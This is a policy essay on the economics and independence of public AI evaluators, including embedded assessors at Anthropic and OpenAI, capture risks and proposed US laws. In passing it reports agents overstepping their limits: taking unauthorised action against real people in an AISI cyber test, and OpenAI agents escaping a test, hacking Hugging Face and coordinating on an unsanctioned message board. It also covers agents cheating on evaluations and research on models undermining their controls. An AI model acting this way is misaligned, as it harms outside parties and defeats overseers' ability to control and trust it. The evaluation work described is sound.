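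For example, a test might have five equally weighted questions, of difficulty 1 to 5, with φ equal to 1 for a question exactly at the frontier, 0.5 for a question one step away, and 0 for a question two or more steps away.

| Difficulty of question | Frontier at 3 | Frontier at 6 | Frontier at 6, questions half leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
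| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Validity of the whole test | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Random error, compared with the first case | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The evaluator could restore the test by adding questions of difficulty 5, 6 and 7. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write it. As models improve, the cost of keeping a test useful then also rises faster and faster. They argue that ten thousand ordinary experts can't replace a hundred excellent ones, who must know their field, understand how AI models fail, and establish the right answer when specialists disagree. In Bond and Glode's example, by contrast, six less able regulators produced more than two able ones.

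The steep rise in cost is an assumption of the model, not one of its results. Difficult questions aren't always expensive to write. A programmer can make a simulated network harder by adding machines, and a mathematician can sometimes spend an hour posing a problem that takes months to solve. The assumption is more convincing for dangerous biology, where the question writer has to know which steps of a procedure people usually fail and can't safely look for help online.

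A worn-out test also has mixed effects on the fourth premise. Once every model gets full marks, the evaluator may underestimate how dangerous the newest one is. If questions from a capability test leak, the evaluator can overestimate the danger, because remembered answers make the model look more able. Leaked questions from a test of good behaviour make the model look better behaved than it is.

### The market for expert-written tasks

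Esposito and Zhang's evidence that expert judgement is scarce comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Its records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than they reported earning in their main jobs. The quarter of these people with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that this pay premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

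These figures need some caution. A company that sells access to experts benefits when people believe experts are scarce, and the full wage study was still in preparation when Esposito and Zhang published. The professionals reported their own earnings from their main jobs. Freelancers also rarely get paid leave or pension contributions, so part of the premium may only replace those benefits. The pay difference between hard and easy tasks is better evidence, because both groups of workers used the same platform.

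A public evaluator could afford premiums of this size. Suppose specialists who normally earn $150 an hour spend 40 hours writing each of 100 tasks. The tasks would cost $600,000 without a premium and $900,000 with a 50% premium. That is much more than the cost of computing for one test, but the evaluator can reuse the tasks on many models until they become too easy or leak.

The platform's wages show what experts receive, but developers rarely disclose what they pay the company that supplies the experts or how many tasks they buy. The clearest public prices are for Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers offered $5,000 each for the 50 best questions in 2024 and $500 each for the next 500. Developers probably spend far more on tasks for training. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces and similar environments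 for training models. Tasks with automatic graders can be used for training or testing, so a public evaluator competes with the much larger training business for the people who write them.

OpenAI commissioned the core 300 problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from the research group Epoch AI and owns them. McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 FrontierMath problems in their study, so solving one more changes the score by more than 8 percentage points. They warn that single problems could affect the results and that newer models may have trained on the public problems. This is probably the clearest case in AI testing of a public body reaching a less certain finding because it had fewer expert-written questions, though a shortage of mathematics problems matters less for safety than a shortage of biology problems would.

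### Whether cheaper tokens solve the problem

Token prices are falling quickly. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and 20% less for Fable 5.2. OpenAI made the same cuts between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and also cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.40. For an agent with the mix of tokens assumed above, Astra became about 40% cheaper. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, even though each token cost more.

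Falling token prices make it cheaper to repeat an old test, but they would have to fall by roughly 70 to 83% every year to offset the growth in tokens suggested by AISI's formula. Open-weight models can bring savings that large, but an evaluator can't measure what an expensive American model can do by testing a cheaper Chinese one.

Lower prices also help attackers. If the price of tokens falls by 40%, a criminal with $1,000 can buy two-thirds more of them, and the evaluator still has to spend $1,000 per run to see what the criminal could do. However, the evaluator only has to match a plausible attacker's spending, not the developer's. It can afford to do this for most criminals, though probably not for a hostile state prepared to spend millions of dollars on one target.

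### What shared tools save

Other evaluators have saved a good deal of work by using AISI's Inspect software. AISI says that more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect and that its companion library holds over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave up its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and the American centre uses it too. In October 2026 AISI added Transect, which helps a tester follow an agent's work and check conclusions against the transcript.

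The software is a small part of what a long test requires. Evaluators also need secure machines to run untrusted code, records of every call to a developer's model, and engineers to maintain the system. AISI published a guide to this infrastructure in June 2026 because teams had been building it from scratch. Security is hard even for AISI, which found during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026 that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It has since changed its safeguards.

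Sharing works less well for test questions than for software. In Esposito and Zhang's terms, the 200 ready-made evaluations have a high z, because anyone can read them. They are useful for comparisons and for training new staff, but they can't replace hard questions that developers haven't seen.

### What AI can do for the evaluator

AI could save the most labour in reading transcripts. A person who took four hours to read each of 1,000 long runs would need about two years. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, this would cost $700,000, or 15 times the maximum cost of the runs themselves at Fable's price.

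CAISI, as the American centre was then called, judged that it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript, so it used language models to look for cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends such tools partly because agents now work for longer. People can then read the runs that the AI reviewer flags, plus a random sample of the rest. A sample of about 30 should reveal cheating if it is common and the reader recognises it.

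An AI reviewer can miss things too, as Jang's did when it read companies' crash descriptions. Cheating may be harder to recognise than a rear-end collision, especially if the agent uses a method no one has seen before. McFadyen and colleagues also relied on a language model to decide when an agent was repeating itself, and cautioned that the model's reliability might differ between benchmarks.

Agents can probably also help write tasks, particularly in software, where a computer can check that a task has a solution. They will save less in fields where the answer depends on a laboratory experiment or the judgement of a few specialists. Someone still has to confirm that the answer is right, and if the agent could do that reliably, the question might already be too easy for the models under test.

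### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Evaluators can skip some repeat runs without shortening the others. AISI's free optstop package tracks the uncertainty in a score and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97% without affecting the scores. The cut would be smaller if an evaluator had planned only a few runs of each task. The package also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the evaluator may be looking for a single rare success. It therefore reduces testing least on some of the most worrying tasks.

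Forecasting the results of the long runs themselves would save more. In AISI's illustration, success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points for each doubling. If that continued, the model would reach about 35% at 100 million and 53% at a billion. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, found that each doubling eventually brought smaller gains. All four systems kept improving, so stopping early would have understated their ability, but extending a straight line from their period of fastest improvement would have overstated it.

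Short runs are least informative about tasks that a model solves only after using many tokens. If an agent never succeeds before 10 million tokens, a thousand runs of 2 million tokens will all fail, leaving the evaluator no trend in success rates to extrapolate. It can help to measure partial progress, such as whether an agent completed five or 25 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, although the agent may never get past the next step.

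Forecasts may also go out of date with each generation, because newer models make better use of long runs. AISI is working on forecasting the results of large-budget runs but lists this as an open question. For now, an evaluator could run most tasks on small budgets and spend its largest budgets on a few of the longest tasks, repeating those runs for each important new model to check whether the forecast still holds.

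## Who the evaluator depends on

An evaluator that can't afford long test runs can ask the developer for free tokens. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from companies it works with. Developers can also lend an evaluator office space, unreleased models or their engineers' time. Borrowing could weaken the fifth premise because it gives the evaluator things it couldn't buy, but the firm being tested can stop lending them.

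### Four questions about independence

An evaluation is independent, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time. Four questions cover most of this:

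1. Who pays for the work?
2. Who grants access to the model, and who can withdraw it?
3. Who can stop or alter publication?
4. Who is likely to hire the evaluator's staff next?

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it. In their study of 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Joint exercises by national AI institutes showed a similar split. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model.

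Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the donor can't take it back at will during the funded period. They count a developer's credits as only partly the evaluator's. By that standard, the new British biosecurity laboratory will depend partly on OpenAI and Anthropic, because it will use their credits.

An evaluator is dependent on a firm if the firm could take away something it needs. Outsiders can often see this dependence from a contract, whereas capture shows only in the evaluator's conduct. Dependence can lead to capture without any threat or bribe, because researchers who rely on a company's resources may avoid findings that could lead the company to deny them access in the future.

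Even an evaluator that cares only about safety can face this pressure. Suppose it expects to find 20 serious faults over the next five years if it keeps its access, and believes that publishing an embarrassing fault today has a 10% chance of ending that access. Publishing would reveal one fault but make the evaluator miss two future ones on average, so it might decide not to publish. A legal right of access would remove this dilemma.

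AISI has no such right. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The report came two weeks before the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR researchers access similar to that of its own staff, which makes them embedded assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own.

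The case for evaluators working inside a developer is that some dangers arise long before a model is finished. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an evaluator can't see those from outside.

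METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

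The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. METR may have agreed the terms of this assessment separately.

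METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. The finding prompted calls for regulation, so publishing it is some evidence that METR can report unwelcome results. The evidence is weak because a developer may also like customers to know that its research is speeding up.

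On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the withheld information could help other developers advance faster. It accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence.

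Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the scheme began that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it worked also hosted some of those employees. There is no evidence that these ties changed a finding. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which would be true even without these social ties.

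### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

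| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money and resources | No payment from Anthropic, which supplies tokens, laptops and office space | No payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| Limits on publication | Redactions but no veto | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

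OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it lets the firm under test reject a tester. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

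The ban on publishing results about internal models weakens one of the main reasons for embedding. If Transluce finds dangerous behaviour in a model that OpenAI never releases, it can tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

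Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. These limits could keep assessors from learning about serious problems that employees know about. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that a car had dragged a pedestrian, but an assessor who could speak only to approved staff might not have met any of them.

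OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Its agreements with METR already give the assessor more discretion in some respects. METR will set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay can protect the public if OpenAI needs time to fix a security flaw. But Lionel Tarassenko's remark implies that a new generation of models arrives every four months. If so, after a four-month delay the findings could describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

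The agreements include cooling-off periods, which normally restrict how soon people can move between an assessor and the firm. These periods matter because a developer could hire an assessor's staff or buy the organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like consultancy than an independent check.

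### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike METR's staff, those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't send them home or redact what they tell the regulator. But their findings are mostly confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR.

Even legal powers did not prevent resident examiners from becoming deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to lead a review of its failures before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and had been less aggressive in looking for problems and making banks fix them. One staff member said capture was visible within three weeks.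 Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra and assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She secretly recorded a conversation in which her superior urged her to drop the view that the bank had no policy at all. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, and she sued, claiming that she had lost her job for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts rejected her case on legal grounds. The recordings, which journalists published in 2014, fit the culture that Beim had described, but they don't prove capture, because colleagues can honestly disagree about whether a weak policy counts as a policy.

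The New York Fed had its own income and a right to information, so it did not depend on the banks in the way METR depends on Anthropic, although commercial banks own its shares and elect part of its board. Its supervisors could still become deferential from working beside the same bankers every day and wanting their cooperation. An evaluator can therefore do well on most of the four questions and still be captured.

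After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve gave a central committee more control over the supervision of the largest banks, so the teams stationed at each bank had less say in final decisions. In 2016 it increased the number of senior examiners who are barred for a year from taking jobs at banks they recently oversaw. Supervisors also rotate examiners between banks, but a team can lose knowledge of a bank when its members change. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the supervision of a JPMorgan unit that lost more than $6 billion in 2012, and found that the supervisory team had lost much of its knowledge of the unit in a reorganisation at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

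AI assessors face the same trade-off. Transluce's staff are unlikely to grow very close to OpenAI in six weeks, but they may leave before they understand its systems. Assessors assigned to a developer could report to colleagues who work elsewhere and have never met the developer's staff, much as resident examiners now answer to a committee.

### Suppliers with an interest in the result

A public evaluator can buy or borrow its tests from a company that a developer partly owns. In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests. The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Meta's competitors Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale.

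Scale already had a joint research agreement with the US centre, announced in February 2025. The agreement's first product was DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts assembled the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

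This gives a small agency tests it might have struggled to write. The government kept some control, since it chose chemistry as the subject and will decide what to do about the results. But Scale employs the people who built the test, and it has offered to build more in any field the government wants. If the centre accepted, it could come to rely on Scale for much of its programme.

Meta's ownership creates two further risks. Someone at Scale might pass the secret questions to Meta, or Scale might prefer subjects in which Meta's models do well. The stake, Wang's move and the agreement with the centre are documented, but there is no public evidence of a leak or a biased choice of subject. Bias is less likely here because the government chose the subject. Scale would also damage its business with other developers if it were caught helping Meta.

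The centre could probably afford to own some tests outright, which would let it choose who saw the questions. If a specialist took five hours to write each question at $150 an hour, 600 questions would cost $450,000, or 4.5% of its yearly budget. Reviewing them would add to the cost, and the centre would still have to find the specialists.

Developers have also bought or hired whole teams that build testing tools. In April 2025, OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which made software for evaluating AI products. That August, Anthropic hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, a similar company. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose open-source software tests AI applications for security flaws.

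These companies mostly served businesses, so the immediate loss to public evaluators was probably small. But a public evaluator that relies on one supplier for a rare skill could suddenly lose access to that skill if a developer bought the supplier.

### Political control of the US centre

Public money protects an evaluator from having to please developers, but leaves it dependent on politicians, who can change its budget, replace its director or forbid it to publish.

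In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The administration must have known about that job when it appointed him, although a government could reasonably worry about putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing that developer and its rivals. After Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned, the head of CAISI's parent agency also became acting director of the centre.

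In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that the centre had found serious security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that publication helped American businesses avoid them.

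There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. A detailed account of how well a model breaks into computers could help criminals choose their tools. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered agencies including the National Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. But a general halt on publication also hides findings that would help defenders and prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have softened a result.

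In November ABC News reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to answer informally to one of its offices. The report relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, though no one has shown that this has happened.

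Others thought that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its earlier position had given it little influence, and independent findings don't protect anyone if officials ignore them. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable in 2026, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

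Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still report publicly. AISI continued to publish in mid-2026 while its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. But this depends on ministers tolerating unwelcome findings.

Politicians and their advisers may also have future employers in mind, and advisers can influence how much money and power the testers receive. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research. The chair of the Commons science committee called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister. Clifford was not testing models, so studies of whether the revolving door makes examiners lenient offer little evidence about his case.

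### Separating payment from choice

A firm that pays its own auditor can also choose one that is likely to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

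The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than an AI model's tendency to deceive. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's findings can depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would resemble the FDA's user fees, but developers could choose whether to take part. The federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

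The main objection is that a developer could stay out, or leave once it expected a hostile audit. The riskiest developers would have the most reason to do so. Congress could make participation compulsory, but the clearing house would still be a federal body and could face the same political pressure that the federation fears.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what auditors should be able to see and how sure they can be. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the techniques for the top two levels don't exist yet. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

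Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor, and a separate body to check the auditors' work. The main objection is that developers might still pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits, but their plan does not depend on finding one. Some contributors also work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if auditing grew.

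The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains a third plan. It would move the US centre out of the standards agency but keep it within the Commerce Department, and authorise $100 million for it. The centre would license private organisations to audit models, and frontier developers would have to hire one. According to Transformer, disagreement over how far the bill should override state laws had left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress by July 2026, but its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

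The main objection to the draft is that a developer could ignore everything its auditor recommended. The centre's power to grant licences and decide who keeps them could make auditors more careful, since a careless one might lose its business. But a president who wanted gentler audits could pressure the centre.

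## How public evaluators could keep an edge

A public evaluator has an edge when it can establish something that the developer cannot, or would not, establish alone. For example, a developer cannot test a competitor's unreleased model. A developer may also withhold what it knows, as Cruise did when it didn't tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An independent evaluator adds little if it only repeats tests that the developer has already run and would have published anyway. To have an edge, it does not need to match the developer's spending or understand the model better overall.

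### Money and pay

A legislature could respond to firms' ability to pay more by giving the evaluator a bigger budget. IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the US centre. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and cyber attacks, but would do little with the intelligence agencies. The equipped version, at up to $84 million, would run a wider set of tests more often and study foreign AI programmes in depth.

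Besides staff pay and the 8% for computing, IFP allows 10% for other overheads and another 10% for contracts and grants. The figures below follow from those percentages.

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $26 million | $84 million |
| Staff | About 57 | About 185 |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

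The computing budgets look small compared with what AISI has paid for long runs. Even at AISI's average price per run, the limited centre could not afford 300 long tests a year. The equipped centre could, but not if many of them used their full token limit.

Congress has been considering less funding than either version. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to write the centre into law. According to Transformer, the bill sets the centre's funding at $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. IFP also points to money that is available without a new law. NIST, the centre's parent agency, has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and its leaders can move roughly 70% of that. Raising the centre's funding from $10 million to $84 million would use almost a tenth of the money they can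 move, at the expense of NIST's other laboratories.

A bigger budget doesn't help much if pay rules stop the centre from spending it on the right people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the usual federal ceiling, and senior researchers five times as much or more. IFP wants the centre to use existing exceptions to pay its senior researchers above the ceiling. Paying 20 of them $400,000, the most the FDA can offer its specialists, instead of the $195,200 ceiling would cost about $4.1 million more a year. Someone who could earn five times the ceiling would still give up almost $600,000 a year. The higher salary would probably do more to keep mid-career staff, whose outside offers are lower.

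The federation would avoid the civil service pay scale by creating a national AI laboratory. A contractor such as a university would run it with federal money, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. But the federation compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, or $186,000 per person to cover all costs. That is about half of what IFP allows, so freedom from federal pay rules does not guarantee salaries that match those at frontier AI companies. New laboratories of this kind have also taken about 18 months to set up. If the length of cyber tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every five months, those tasks will be 12 times as long by the time the laboratory opens.

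IFP also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a non-profit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work. The federation doubts that such a foundation could sustain large-scale testing, though it could pay for fellowships quickly. If developers donated to the foundation, the centre would depend partly on the firms it tests.

A compulsory levy would be safer, because no developer could threaten to stop giving. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, defines a "very large" developer as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years and has revenues above $5 billion. If the six developers in the White House's accord each spent only that $10 billion over three years, a levy of 0.42% on their AI spending would raise $84 million a year. The FDA's experience suggests that Congress should set the rate itself and make no promises about how quickly the evaluator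 will work. Income from the levy could still fall sharply if the industry cut its spending, perhaps just when developers were also cutting their safety teams.

### Powers to see a model and to stop it

Public evaluators can't buy access that a developer refuses to sell, but the law can compel the developer to hand over information, give access to a model, or keep the model off the market. Each of these powers counters the fifth premise, and under the first two, access no longer depends on price.

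The European Union has all three powers, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. A developer that refused the Office, as some have refused AISI, could face a large fine. But the Office has been able to impose fines for only four months, too short a time to show whether it will fine a large company or how well its staff would test a model they had forced a developer to give them access to.

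In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but AISI still tests models only when companies invite it to.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious US bills that were before Congress or in draft by 4 December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

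The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. A developer that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

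Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal court | A regulator, before release |
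| Who has to make the case | The government | The government | In effect, the developer |
| What happens if nobody acts | The model goes on sale | The model goes on sale | The model stays off the market |

The last row matters most for an evaluator with few staff. Under the first two plans, the government has nothing to act on if the evaluator misses a danger, so the evaluator's computing power and skill at finding dangers remain decisive. A licence moves much of the work to the developer, as drug approval does. ARI, an advocacy group, made a related complaint that the July text would leave the first decision on releasing a risky model to a company with a strong incentive to release it.

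Licensing has its own weakness, since no one has agreed which test results should count as too dangerous. Without a good measure, a regulator might approve almost everything, or block models for reasons that have little to do with safety. The risk of blocking models for unrelated reasons is the best argument for Anthropic's draft, because under it a court would at least have asked for evidence before the government blocked Mythos and Fable.

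Critics replied that the draft favours the developer in the hearing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of releasing the model. The evaluators would not need a licence, but they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and has hinted at other changes.

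Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* compares the July text with the earlier draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered $100 million a year for three years, pay above the federal scale and wide authority to charge fees. The July text provided no budget or special pay and very little power to charge fees, yet it gave a new official 180 days to write most of the rules. NHTSA also had strong legal powers when it lost nearly half of its automated vehicle team.

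### What only governments know

To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at and which published accounts are wrong. Much of that knowledge is classified, so developers can't buy it and the second premise fails for this resource. An evaluator with threat intelligence on how much real attackers spend and what tools they use can also set realistic token limits instead of guessing.

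In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests, though these provide little evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to get past it. The company could not have judged alone which questions were worrying, and the agency was able to share its knowledge through the filter without handing over its secrets.

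President Trump's June 2026 order on classified cyber testing applies the same idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the classified standard. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they are released even to trusted partners. The federation objects that the same agency sets and applies the standard, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold clearances and take no money from developers, check the assessments. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

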